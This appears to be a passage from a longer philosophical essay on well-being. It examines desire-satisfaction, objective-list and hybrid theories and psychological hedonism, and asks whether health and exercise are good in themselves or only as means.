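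Health can still count under the restriction. If Ana also wants to be healthy for its own sake, with a strength of 3, then getting everything she wants gives her a score of 13. So the desire theorist needs to know how strongly she wants health for its own sake, and can't determine this from her gym attendance.

Heathwood later came to doubt the restriction. He imagines a father who very much wants to see As on his son's report card. When the As arrive, this seems good for the father, even though he may want them only as a means to something else. One could reply that the father also wants his son to do well for its own sake, or that the father benefits because he is delighted. These replies seem to save the restriction in this case, but they depend on finding a suitable final desire behind the ordinary one, and people are often unsure what their final desires are.

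### Actual and informed desires

A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so a theory restricted to final desires still implies that eating it would be good for him. Many desire theorists conclude that what is good for us is what we *would* want if we knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. Sidgwick discussed an early version of this view, on which a person's good is what he would desire if he could foresee perfectly what getting it would be like.

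Heathwood thinks that the simple theory already gives the right answer. If the man's desire for the pie has a strength of 6, eating it is worth 6 to him in itself. But he will then spend days wanting not to be sick and wanting to do things he can't do, and these frustrations may lower his well-being by 40. The theory implies that he would be better off overall without the pie. It does imply that eating the pie would be good for him if we ignored the effects, but that seems true.

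The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a harder case. A young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood is offered the chance to leave and become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives are like, so he chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, yet he might have been better off if he had left. A defender of the actual-desire theory can reply that the young man would have acquired new desires after leaving. If he would have satisfied those more fully than he satisfies his desires in the monastery, leaving would have been better for him, even though he didn't want to leave.

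The informed version has its own problems. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. Some theorists therefore ask what a fully informed Griffin would want for the actual one. But the informed Griffin might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. We could stipulate that he wants whatever is good for the actual Griffin, but then we would be relying on the idea of what is good for someone, which the theory was supposed to explain.

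A more basic difficulty is that the further a person's informed desires are from her actual ones, the less reason there is to think that satisfying them would appeal to *her*. This appeal was a large part of the case for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a desire theorist should count only desires people actually have. If something could benefit a person merely because she would want it if she knew more, the theory would be an objective-list theory that uses informed desires to find out what is on the list.

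### Parfit's addict

Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he would give you a lifetime's supply. The injections would be neither pleasant nor painful, but going without one would soon become agonising.

If each morning's desire has a strength of 9, satisfying it adds 9 points a day. You may also wish you weren't an addict, and that frustrated wish may take away 5 points a day. You still gain 4 points a day, or 1,460 a year, compared with your life without the drug. Few people would accept the offer. The desire theorist can't reply that you want the drug only as a means of avoiding pain, since we can suppose that you come to want it for its own sake.

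Parfit's solution is to count only "global" desires, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, and the global theory counts only this preference, however many daily desires the drug would create and satisfy. The theory also lets us say that Haydn's life is better for someone who prefers it as a whole to any length of floating, even if the floating would eventually satisfy more desires in total.

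But many people never form preferences about their lives as a whole, and infants and animals can't, although their lives can go well or badly. It also isn't obvious that such preferences should always take priority. A man may resolve at twenty to live austerely until he dies and never change his mind, even though he finds almost every day hard to endure.

Heathwood (2019) describes a further problem in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them only by diverting it onto yourself. You do so because you think their lives matter as much as yours. You get the outcome you most prefer, but surely not the one that is best for you. A theory that adds up satisfied desires can easily explain this, because you would have satisfied many more desires if you had lived. A theorist who stops adding up desires in order to deal with the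 addict can no longer give this explanation.

### Wanting something and finding it appealing

Heathwood's own solution relies on an ambiguity in the word "want". In an example from Justin Gosling, a man has worked all morning and longs to go for a walk in the country. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and needs his company, and he goes to see the acquaintance instead, with a sinking heart. He must have wanted to go in one sense, since he freely chose to, but in another sense he didn't want to go at all.

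A person has a merely behavioural desire for something if she is disposed to act in ways that she thinks will bring it about. We measure the strength of this desire by what she would choose the thing over. She desires something in the "genuine attraction" sense if it appeals to her and she feels some enthusiasm for it, and the strength of this desire is how much it appeals to her. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. This fits well with Railton's requirement, which concerns what a person finds attractive rather than what she would choose.

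One of Heathwood's examples is a smoker who spends a month craving cigarettes and resisting. At each moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet he would surely call the month awful. If only genuine attraction counts, it was awful, because smoking appealed to him throughout and abstaining did not, and the benefits of abstaining come later. The same may be true of the runner who drags herself out of bed on a wet November morning. She chose to run, so she wanted to in the behavioural sense, but on Heathwood's view that alone is no reason to think the run was good for her in itself.

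The addict's injections may hold no appeal for him either. If he just finds himself reaching for the syringe, satisfying his desire does him no good. If the injections do appeal to him and have no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that they benefit him. He thinks giving someone such a drug is then more like introducing her to a new food or hobby. The comparison is persuasive if she doesn't mind having the desire, but less so if she wishes every day that she were rid of it, because few people feel that way about a hobby.

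Heathwood considers whether his view leaves out too much. He imagines a being that is disposed to win at chess but feels no enthusiasm for winning and doesn't mind losing. He thinks winning doesn't benefit this being, just as it didn't benefit the chess computer Deep Blue. Readers who disagree may be picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who is calm but does care about things.

A drawback of the restriction is that we can no longer tell directly from people's choices which desires matter. People choose both to go for walks and to visit depressed acquaintances, and an economist who sees only the choices can't tell which of these activities appealed to them.

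### Counting blades of grass

John Rawls imagined a talented person whose only aim is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about her other options. She wants to count grass for its own sake, she has thought about her life as a whole, and we can suppose that the work appeals to her. So none of the restrictions considered so far rules out her desire. Someone might insist that no fully informed person could want to live this way, but it is hard to see what information would put her off, except that counting grass isn't worth doing.

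Heathwood accepts that the grass-counter is doing well. He explains our contrary reaction by saying that we can judge a life by its excellence or achievements as well as by how good it is for the person living it. Her life is poor in those other respects, but we would probably harm her if we forced her to stop counting.

This explanation is reasonable, since people do confuse these judgments. To separate them, we could compare her with a second woman who is equally drawn to number theory, gets just as much of what she wants and is just as content, and ask whether the second woman's life is better *for her*. Heathwood asks something similar about twins in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped music while the other listens to Mozart through headphones. If both want and enjoy their music equally, he sees no reason to think that the second twin is better off. Many people will agree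 about an hour of bad music but hesitate about a lifetime of counting grass. Those who think that the number theorist is better off have to reject the desire theory, but they can't adopt hedonism instead, because a hedonist also has to rank the two women equally if they feel the same amount of pleasure.

### Desires about distant matters

In another of Parfit's examples, you meet a stranger whose disease people believe is fatal, and you strongly want her to recover. You never see her again, and years later, without your knowing, she recovers. The simple theory implies that her recovery made your life go better, which is hard to believe. In 2005, Heathwood defended the simple theory against the grass-counter and similar cases, but said he thought it was probably false because of this one.

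One response is to count only desires that are about the person's own life. Mark Overvold proposed that a desire should count only if what the person wants could not be the case at a given time unless that person existed then. The stranger can be well whether or not you exist, so your desire for her recovery doesn't count. But this also excludes a football fan's desire that her team win, and it seems odd to say that the victory she has hoped for all season does her no good in itself.

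Heathwood responds by counting a desire as satisfied only if the person is aware that it is. The fan who watches her team win then benefits, and you would benefit if you heard that the stranger had recovered. But the theory must also deny that a spouse's affair harms someone who never finds out and never feels its effects. This change brings the theory much closer to one on which only experiences matter.

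The two responses have different implications for health. Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to be free of cancer. She has a small tumour that no doctor has noticed, and it disappears without ever causing a symptom. Overvold's theory implies that the satisfaction of her desire benefits her, because the desire is about her own body. Heathwood's implies that it doesn't, because she was never aware of any change. If we think she was better off once the tumour had gone, even apart from the illness it might have caused later, we have a reason to prefer Overvold's theory. But it is hard to set that possible illness aside when judging whether she was better off.

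A few desire theorists accept that the stranger's recovery benefits you. They can say that the benefit is small, since by then you may have forgotten her and no longer want anything for her. This reply does not work for the exile, who thinks about her children every day.

### Whether wanting comes first

All these versions leave open which thing is good for the person. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, gives the example of Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the "object view", meeting him is good for her because she wants to meet him. On the "combo view", the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him is good for her. The two views can agree about how well off someone is in every case, so choosing between them won't help with the addict or the grass-counter.

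Van Weelden prefers the object view because Evangeline cares about meeting Shatner, and may not care about the more complicated fact that she has a desire and it is satisfied. If that fact is good for her whether or not she cares about it, the combo view starts to look like an objective-list theory with satisfied desires as the only item.

The object view also helps with Aristotle's objection, which applies to every version of the theory. Aristotle wrote that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia takes this to mean that we want to write a great novel, for example, because we think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy our desire. Spinoza held the opposite view, that we judge things to be good because we desire them.

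A desire theorist can reply that a desire may make something good for us even when we aren't thinking about the desire. Van Weelden borrows an example from Mark Schroeder, in which Ronnie has a reason to go to a party because there will be dancing. Ronnie thinks about the dancing, not about his desire to dance, but he has this reason only because he likes to dance. Similarly, a novelist may think only about her novel, even though writing it is good for her because she wants to write it. So the theory can still be true even if she wouldn't mention her desires when asked what was good about writing.

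This still leaves Aristotle's claim that she wants to write the novel *because* she thinks it good. The desire theorist can reply that she may think great novels are beautiful, or that the world is better for having them. Both could be true before she wanted to write one, and neither implies that writing one would benefit her. The desire theorist can therefore accept that people often want things because they see such value in them, and add that the things become good *for* those people only when they want them.

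But people also think about their own interests. Suppose a man wants friendship because he believes it is good for him in itself. On the desire theory, his reason is mistaken, because friendship was not good for him until he wanted it. If he came to believe this, he might lose the desire, and friendship would then no longer be good for him. The theory uncomfortably implies that a thoughtful person's desires for his own good rest on an error.

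Not all desires rest on a judgment of this kind. Someone who prefers mangoes to papayas doesn't first decide that mangoes are better for her. *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (Wall and Sobel 2025) discusses Wall's proposal that a theory is subjective because of the role it gives to "warrantless" attitudes in explaining what is good for us. A taste for mangoes seems to be such an attitude, and mangoes are quite plausibly good for her simply because she likes them. Friendship and knowledge are harder for the desire theorist to explain in this way, because people who want them for their own sakes often think that anyone without them is missing something, even someone who doesn't want them.

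## The case that some goods benefit us whether or not we feel or want them

Objective-list theorists think friendship would make life better for a man who has no friends, even if he doesn't want any. They say the same about the other goods on their lists.

In *The Desirability of the Good*, published in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, Reichlin (2025) defends the theory and argues that it fits how people ordinarily think about a good life. Reichlin quotes Fletcher's remark that people who say what they ultimately want for themselves and their loved ones will typically mention several things, such as health, pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. They don't think these all reduce to a single value. Fletcher's own list doesn't include health, although the remark mentions it first.

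### Four lists

The legal philosopher John Finnis drew up one of the best-known lists of such goods. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) gives the seven as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Finnis regards these as the most fundamental reasons for action, so his question is a little wider than what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to INFLIBNET's *20th Century Syntheses of Positivism and Natural Law*, an Indian teaching text, Finnis's "life" includes bodily health and freedom from pain.

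| Good | Finnis | Fletcher | Hooker | Reichlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Yes | Not separately | Yes, if important | Yes |
| Achievement | No | Yes | Yes, if significant | Yes |
| Pleasure | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Appreciating beauty | Yes | No | Not separately | Yes |
| Autonomy | As practical reasonableness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Virtue | No | Yes | No | No |
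| Health | As part of life | No | No | Yes |
| Other items | Play, religion | Happiness, self-respect | None | None |

Only friendship is on all four lists. Reichlin's claim that knowledge and achievement are also on every list is too strong, but some of the differences are smaller than they look. Fletcher suggests that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the real benefit is achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. Hooker thinks that if beauty is objective, appreciating it may count as important knowledge. If beauty is more like deliciousness, finding more of it benefits us only through the pleasure or friendship it brings.

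Hooker leaves out virtue because of what he calls the sympathy test. We feel sorry for people who have no friends or achievements, but not for people who fail to live morally good lives, which suggests we don't think they are missing a benefit. Neither Hooker nor Fletcher gives a similar argument against health.

### Why health is a weak candidate

Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance. She dies believing she has solved the case, but she is wrong. Many people will think her life would have been better for her if she had been right, even though it would have felt exactly the same.

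Suppose a man has a slightly leaky heart valve. It never causes a symptom or stops him doing anything, and he dies of something else at ninety. Few people would think his life would have been better for him with a perfect valve. So health, unlike success, doesn't seem to matter to a person when he can't feel the difference.

Most illnesses do make a difference. Arthritis may leave a cellist in pain, stop her playing and keep her from visiting her friends. But if she had no pain, played as well as ever and saw her friends as often, it would be hard to say what harm the inflamed joints were still doing her. Friendship seems different, because many people will think that someone whose friends secretly despise her lacks something important, even if she gets all the company and help that real friends would provide.

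The sympathy test gives little support to the claim that health is good in itself. We feel sorry for people who are ill, but we also feel sorry for people who can't get medicine, which Hooker himself counts as merely instrumental. To learn anything from our sympathy, we would have to set aside everything that illness does to the rest of a person's life, and then our sympathy for the man with the leaky valve more or less disappears.

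Exercise is an even weaker candidate than health, since people often do it for their health. If someone proved that health and exercise were only means, Hooker and Fletcher could keep their lists unchanged, and Reichlin would have to remove one item. To refute objective-list theory itself, a hedonist would need to show that friendship, knowledge, achievement and everything else on the lists except pleasure are also only means.

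### Arguments that health is more than a means

Reichlin thinks that health does have final value, and he has a test for what belongs on a list. A good passes if:

- most people want it most of the time;
- most people who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before;
- the satisfaction it gives is lasting;
- people who have it without noticing can come to appreciate what it does for them;
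- people miss it deeply when they lose it.

He thinks health meets all five conditions, the last especially clearly. We get no ordinary pleasure from being healthy and may not even notice that we are. He quotes the French surgeon René Leriche, who called health "life lived in the silence of the organs". But when we fall ill, we realise how much it was contributing.

But a supply of clean water seems to pass this test too. Almost everyone wants it, people who get it for the first time are lastingly glad of it, and those who have always had it hardly notice it until it fails. Yet clean water is surely good for us only because of its effects. So the test may show that something is very important to people without showing that they should value it for its own sake. Reichlin adds that a disease we haven't noticed can harm us by reducing our chances of enjoying positive experiences, but a hedonist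 would say the same.

Perfectionists argue instead that developing characteristic human capacities is good in itself, a view Thomas Hurka defends in *Perfectionism* (1993). If the relevant capacities include bodily ones, a runner who builds her heart and lungs is developing her nature as directly as a student who learns to follow a proof. Her fitness would then be good for her apart from anything she does with it. A perfectionist could say that the man's leaky valve made him worse off, but so slightly that we overlook the loss.

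As Reichlin points out, several perfectionists count only capacities unique to human beings. Running isn't one of them, since horses do it better. A perfectionist can drop the uniqueness requirement, but she then has to say which of our many physical abilities are worth developing, because nobody thinks that learning to wiggle his ears improves a man's life.

It is also unclear whether perfection benefits the person who achieves it. A champion swimmer who hates swimming may be an excellent example of a human being, but it doesn't obviously follow that her life is good *for her*. The philosopher L. W. Sumner sharply separates these two kinds of value. Bloodworth (2007), in *Exercise, health and well-being*, a doctoral thesis at Swansea University, rejects the separation, arguing that whatever is central to our humanity will also be central to our well-being. That is plausible for friendship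 and thought, but it is hard to see why it should hold for every physical excellence.

Bloodworth relies mainly on the capability view of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as playing, and a capability is her real opportunity to be or do it. Nussbaum lists the capabilities she thinks a fully human life requires, including bodily health, which she thinks has value in itself. She intends the list as a guide to what governments owe their citizens, but Bloodworth adapts it into a theory of well-being. He contrasts her view with James Griffin's view that health is only a means to the things that make a life good.

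Two women might spend the winter at home with their books. One could go walking in the hills whenever she liked, but prefers to read. The other gets too breathless to reach the end of her street, but she also likes reading best. They read the same books with the same pleasure, and neither ever thinks about walking. If the first woman is better off, it must be because of what she could do. Bloodworth borrows from the economist Amartya Sen the idea that freedom to choose itself contributes to well-being, though he thinks this holds only for the freedom to do certain valuable things.

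On the capability view, health can be more than a means in one sense. A training plan makes someone able to walk uphill, but healthy lungs are *part* of that ability. Bloodworth accordingly defines health as a bodily and mental state that ensures we can function in valuable ways. On that definition, though, all the value of health seems to come from the activities it makes possible, so someone asking whether health has value of its own may feel that the definition answers a different question.

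Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, reaches a similar view of the body without using a list of goods. He thinks that a person does well to the extent that she resembles a flourishing agent, who has her own values, acts on them successfully and maintains the physical and psychological attributes that dispose her to succeed. A strong heart can therefore be part of doing well, not only because of the successes it leads to. But if her heart matters only because it disposes her to succeed, crediting her with both the heart and the success may be double counting, as it was to count both Ana's gym membership and her enjoyment.

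### Running in order to stay capable

Although Bloodworth thinks highly of health, he concludes that exercise has only instrumental value. He argues that it benefits people mainly by preserving what they are able to do, not by giving them pleasure.

Bloodworth describes a scholar who cares only about intellectual work and doesn't exercise. She can sit at her desk all day without pain, see her friends and go where she likes, so she may be doing perfectly well now. He doesn't think taking up a sport would necessarily improve her present life. But years of inactivity make it more likely that she will later have a bad back and be able to work only for short periods, so some exercise now may protect the life she wants to lead.

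On this account, feeling good is neither necessary nor sufficient for exercise to benefit someone. Dull stretches may do nothing for a man's mood but keep him able to lift his grandchildren, and a person with an exercise addiction may feel wonderful while harming herself.

If the runner took this view, she would still value running indirectly, but she would explain it to her friend differently. She would say that she runs to stay fit, so that at seventy-five she can still get to choir practice without help and sing. A hedonist would expect her to add that she enjoys choir practice, but Bloodworth thinks she doesn't need to, because the company and the music are good for her whether or not she enjoys them.

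Sport can do more than keep people capable. Bloodworth thinks a game of football can itself be an instance of play or friendship, which are on Nussbaum's list, yet he calls this argument instrumental too, because there are other ways to play and make friends. That doesn't follow, because a woman who is friends with Ruth could have been friends with someone else, but her friendship with Ruth is still an instance of friendship and not a means to it. Bloodworth himself quotes Mary Midgley's observation that a chess player wants to play chess, not to do some general intellectual activity that happens to take the form of chess, and that halma would be a poor substitute.

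Exercise can also be an achievement. McNaughton and Rawling write in *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism* (2001) that we judge an accomplishment by both its outcome and the manner of the performance, and that it counts as an achievement only if it is worthwhile. Hooker, following Hurka, thinks long and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones. Running a marathon after a year of training seems to qualify, particularly if it took planning and nerve. If so, the marathon is good for the runner in itself, even if the pleasure of finishing wears off by the evening.

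But most exercise is neither very difficult nor part of anything larger. Most people who spend forty minutes on a treadmill to lower their blood pressure would happily skip it if a pill did the same job. So even if running a marathon is finally good for someone, it doesn't follow that being fit enough to run one is.

### Whether the lists are arbitrary

The lists differ, and critics ask why these things are on them and not others. Fletcher replies that explanation has to stop somewhere in every theory. It isn't clear that a hedonist can say anything informative about why pleasure is good for us, or a desire theorist about why it is good for us to get what we want. This is a fair reply, but Fletcher leaves the value of six things unexplained, and the hedonist only one. That gives hedonism some advantage, though list theorists will say it matters little if hedonism is wrong about the sleuth.

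Even if we can't explain why friendship is good for us, we may still have reasons to put it on the list. Fletcher suggests comparing lives, much as Hooker does, to find goods we should add to the list or remove from it. He admits that these comparisons can mislead us, for example when something's instrumental value distracts us.

Hooker also argues that friendship is a separate good from achievement. Some friendships are achievements, such as Frieda's decades-long friendship with the moody and self-destructive Markus, so someone might say that friendship benefits us only as a kind of achievement. But Hooker thinks that the more we have of any good, the less we benefit from a further instance of it. If friendship were just another achievement, a first friend would add little to a life already full of achievements, but in fact a first friend would add a great deal. The argument doesn't show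 that friendship benefits us beyond the pleasure it brings, since a lonely high achiever would probably enjoy having a friend very much.

Reichlin thinks that list theorists should try to explain more. The philosopher Andrew Moore says that each good is its own good-maker, but Reichlin argues that all the goods on his own list share the property of being desirable, as his five conditions define it. But he also says that people's desires only reveal that friendship is good and don't make it good. (If they did, he would be a desire theorist.) Similarly, a thermometer shows that a child has a fever but doesn't explain the fever. So the conditions might help us decide what to put on the list without explaining why those things are good.

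Where Reichlin explains what makes things desirable, he appeals to human nature. He says friendship suits us because we are social animals, and knowledge suits us because we are intelligent ones. He recognises that this is close to perfectionism, but he doesn't think a list theorist needs a metaphysical theory of human nature or a single ideal of human life. His explanation stops at the claim that what suits creatures like us is good for us, and a critic can ask why.

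### Goods that leave a person cold

The requirement that a benefit engage the person who receives it is a more serious problem for list theorists. Fletcher agrees that it rules out some lists. If the only goods were living in a certain kind of community and doing a certain kind of work, someone could have an excellent life and loathe it.

He thinks his own list avoids this problem because everything on it partly consists in a positive attitude. Having a friend requires feeling some affection, and achieving a goal requires aiming at it. So a person who has these goods is never completely indifferent to them.

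This works fairly well for friendship, although Reichlin objects that someone can care about her friend without ever having wanted friendship. It works less well for achievement. Crisp's joyless novelist, R, aims to finish her book, so she has the attitude Fletcher requires. But she may want to finish it only in the sense that she is disposed to do what it takes, and Heathwood thinks that kind of wanting has nothing to do with well-being. If her life seems worthless to her because nothing in it appeals to her, pointing out that she was trying to write a novel doesn't help.

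Fletcher's reply doesn't work for health. People can be healthy while asleep, while hating their bodies, or without ever having thought about their health. Anyone who puts health on the list therefore needs a different reply.

Reichlin replies that most reasonable people come to appreciate the goods on his list once they have experienced them. For example, shy people who don't want friends are often glad to have them after someone persuades them to try. He accepts that a few people may never appreciate a particular good, but thinks it would still benefit them. His reply makes the problem less common but doesn't solve it, because the original objection was about people who will never care about these goods.

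Hooker rejects the requirement altogether. He imagines a woman who finds herself in a relationship she didn't choose and resents it for years. Eventually she sees that it was one of the most significant things in her life and thinks it had been good for her all along. If she is right, it would have been good for her even if she had died without realising it. Hooker adds that her distress was bad for her and might have outweighed the benefit.

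The example is persuasive partly because we naturally assume the relationship gave her comfort or support that she didn't notice. A hedonist can then say that she was happier than she thought. If we stipulate that she got no pleasure from it and would have gone on resenting it however long she lived, it is much less clear that it did her any good.

### Requiring both

Hybrid theorists accept that a benefit must engage us, but deny that engagement is enough. In Joseph Raz's influential version, well-being consists in the whole-hearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. Rawls's grass-counter pursues her goal whole-heartedly, but counting grass isn't worthwhile, so her success doesn't benefit her. Someone who pursues a worthwhile career while resenting every minute of it doesn't benefit either.

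Versions differ in how much engagement they require. Raz requires only that people not be prey to attitudes such as resentment or self-hatred, so R might qualify, since she doesn't resent writing her novel. If we think the novel doesn't benefit her, we need a stricter version that requires enjoyment.

A hedonist can ask, as Crisp did about appreciation, why R's novel shouldn't do her some good even if she doesn't enjoy it. The hybrid theorist can answer that a worthwhile achievement may make the world better without making R's life better *for her*, and that she makes it part of her own good by enjoying it. But the hedonist may then reply that the enjoyment accounts for all the benefit to her.

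The hybrid theorist can answer this by holding enjoyment fixed. Suppose again that the grass-counter and the number theorist are equally content. If the number theorist is better off, something besides enjoyment contributes to well-being. And if R gets no benefit from her novel, being worthwhile isn't enough to make something good for a person. Someone who accepts both judgments has a good reason to adopt a hybrid theory. Someone who accepts only the judgment about R can be a hedonist, and someone who accepts only the judgment about the number theorist can be a list theorist.

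The strictest hybrid theories seem to leave out some simple benefits. Hooker asks us to imagine that Ajay starts having a drink he savours every night before bed, or begins to have unusually pleasant dreams. These pleasures have nothing to do with any worthwhile goal of his, but surely he is a little better off. Raz disagrees. He thinks the sight of a rose may contribute to a flower lover's life but does nothing for the well-being of a man with no interest in flowers, even if he enjoys it. This is hard to believe, and it is even harder to believe that a baby who enjoys a warm bath gets no benefit from it because she isn't pursuing any goals.

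Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, objects that either half of a hybrid theory often seems enough by itself to make something good for a person. He proposes that a thing is good for someone if she cares about it in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes, or both. Ajay can therefore benefit from his drink if he cares about it. But the theory also implies that something can benefit a person who has no interest in it, and hybrid theories had attracted some people because they avoided this implication.

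Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, argues that if we are disposed to take pleasure in something, the thing itself is good for us, not just the pleasure. In one example, an inexperienced violinist would love to have the whole party listening to her, but she is too absorbed in playing to notice whether anyone is. Pallies thinks she is better off if they are listening, although she feels the same either way. He leaves open whether knowledge and achievement are also good for people who take no pleasure in them.

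This gives health a kind of final value without putting it on an objective list of goods. If the runner delights in being fit, her fitness is good for her in itself, and she would be missing something if she were less fit than she believed, even if she never found out. The same may be true of a man who never thinks about his health but would be pleased about it if he did. But if he would be indifferent, his health is good for him only because of what it lets him do and feel.

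## Whether our reasons for wanting things all end in experiences

A runner who enjoys being fit may say that she wants fitness for its own sake. A psychological hedonist will reply that she is mistaken, because people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. If that is true, everyone values health, knowledge and achievement only as means to pleasure or to avoiding pain.

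Psychological hedonists can accept that people sometimes choose a lesser pleasure over a greater one. Sidgwick quotes Mill's remark that people pursue "sensual indulgences to the injury of health" while knowing that health is the greater good. So a man who lights a cigarette against his better judgment is not a counterexample, since the nearer pleasure may be what moves him. A counterexample has to be someone who isn't seeking pleasure or relief at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* suggests a walker who kicks a small stone just for the hell of it, and a dying woman who fights to stay alive although she knows she has much pain and little or no pleasure left. A hedonist can say that the walker enjoys the kick and that the woman secretly hopes for a better week. But we could make up a story like this about any desire, so the fact that we can make one up is no reason to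 believe it.

### Asking "why?" until the answers run out

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume adds that the man might have said instead that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. Either way, Hume thinks the chain of reasons must end somewhere.

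Someone who thinks that people ultimately want only experiences could turn this into an argument:

1. Whatever a person wants, she wants either for its own sake or for the sake of something else.
2. A chain of things wanted for the sake of other things can't go on forever or run in a circle.
3. So every such chain ends in something she wants for its own sake.
4. The chains that start from exercise, health and money end in pleasure or the absence of pain.
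5. So everything she wants, she wants ultimately for the sake of pleasure or the absence of pain.

The first three steps are plausible, but the last doesn't follow. Chains of reasons can all end without ending in the same place, just as bus routes can have different last stops. Step 4 covers only three chains. The argument would work if step 4 were that *every* chain ends in pleasure or the absence of pain, but that is psychological hedonism, which the argument was supposed to prove.

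Hume doesn't draw the hedonist's conclusion. He goes on to say that virtue is also an end, desirable on its own account, though he adds that this is because of the "immediate satisfaction" it conveys. He wanted to show that our ultimate ends depend on feeling and not on reason alone. One can accept that claim and still think that people have feelings in favour of many different things.

Where a conversation stops is also a poor guide to what someone ultimately wants, because we stop asking why when an answer satisfies *us*. "Because it hurts" satisfies nearly everyone, since nearly everyone hates pain. "Because I'd like to know how eyes evolved" will satisfy another curious person, but someone less curious may ask why again. The speaker may then say that the subject is fascinating, to give an answer the questioner can sympathise with. It doesn't follow that he wanted the knowledge in order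 to feel fascinated.

Besides, Hume's man has two reasons for wanting health, and he could add that he also just likes being healthy, without taking back either one. If we write down only one answer to each question, we will miss that he can have several reasons at once.

Hedonists sometimes appeal to simplicity. They argue that we sometimes pursue pleasure, that we can describe every other case in the same way, and that one kind of motive is simpler than many. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Hedonism* replies that we could argue in the same way that people only ever want to survive, or only ever want to improve themselves. On the survival theory, a runner runs to live longer, and perhaps she sees her friends because lonely people die younger. Both theories are as unified as hedonism, and the three can't all be true.

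### Butler on food and stones

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, gives a better-known argument against psychological hedonism itself. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he distinguishes self-love, a person's general desire for her own happiness, from "particular" passions such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of a friend. Out of self-love, we seek external things only as means to happiness, but he thinks the passions are for the things themselves.

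Butler's evidence is that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone. He thinks this is because we have an appetite for food and not for stones. If the enjoyment depends on the appetite, the appetite can't just be a desire for that enjoyment.

A woman who badly wants to win a chess tournament is delighted when she does. Her neighbour, who entered only because the tournament needed more players, wins the following year and feels almost nothing. The first woman's delight seems to depend on her having wanted to win, so it would be an odd explanation of why she wanted to.

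Butler also points out that people will ruin themselves to harm an enemy, just as they will to save a friend. Neither is coolly pursuing his own interests. Feinberg (1978) takes up this point in *Psychological Egoism* and says that malice and hatred are generally no more selfish than benevolence. Hedonists tend to have an explanation for kindness, but spite that ruins the spiteful person is just as awkward for their view.

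Butler's argument seems to refute the claim that every desire is a desire for one's own pleasure. But it doesn't refute every version of psychological hedonism, because some pleasures don't depend on a prior desire. Feinberg distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as a sweet taste or the warmth of a bath, from satisfaction, the feeling that often comes when we get what we want. A baby can enjoy her first taste of sugar without having wanted it, and then want more because of the taste. Food may be a bad example for Butler, since people who aren't hungry are sometimes surprised by how much they enjoy a slice of cake.

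Even when a pleasure depends on a prior desire, we may not want the desired thing for its own sake. Suppose a commuter wants her train to come only so that she can get home to a hot bath. She is pleased when she sees it, and she wouldn't have been if she hadn't wanted it to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how a hedonist can use this idea. A desire is "basic" if a person has it independently of what she thinks its object will bring about. The hedonist can agree that we want food, esteem and knowledge, but say that these desires are never basic, because we have them only when we think these things will bring us pleasure.

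This seems right about the commuter, because we know about the bath. It is harder to believe about the chess player. If the only pleasure she expects is the delight of winning, the hedonist has to say that she wants to win for the sake of a delight that she will feel only if she wants to win. This is possible, since people do take up games for fun, knowing that they will have to care about winning to enjoy them. But once they are playing, they do care about winning, and many still care after the game has stopped being enjoyable.

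Feinberg thinks the hedonist's weakest claim is that satisfaction is the *only* thing anyone wants. If a person's only desire is for satisfaction, then the only desire she can want to satisfy is that one. When we ask what would satisfy it, we get the same answer again and never reach anything she could go and get. So a sensible hedonist will say that people's desires ultimately depend on pleasant sensations. Feinberg replies that this is plainly false of many people, such as the Christian martyrs who went to face the lions. He also thinks it is rarely true of ordinary meals. When he is very hungry, he wants to eat the steak and potatoes in front of him, and the pleasant taste is usually a by-product.

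### Money, and other means that people come to love

Mill gives the hedonist another way to explain the miser or the chess player. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since it is worth only what it will buy. But because people associate it with everything else they want, many come to want it for itself. His evidence is that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing as the desires for the things it would buy fade.

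Purely instrumental desires don't behave this way. A man who wants an umbrella only to stay dry loses interest in it when the rain stops. An old man who has everything he wants to buy but still lies awake over a small loss on his savings seems to want the money itself. So a desire that began as instrumental need not stay that way. Someone may take up rowing to lose weight, lose it by spring, and find he would hate to stop.

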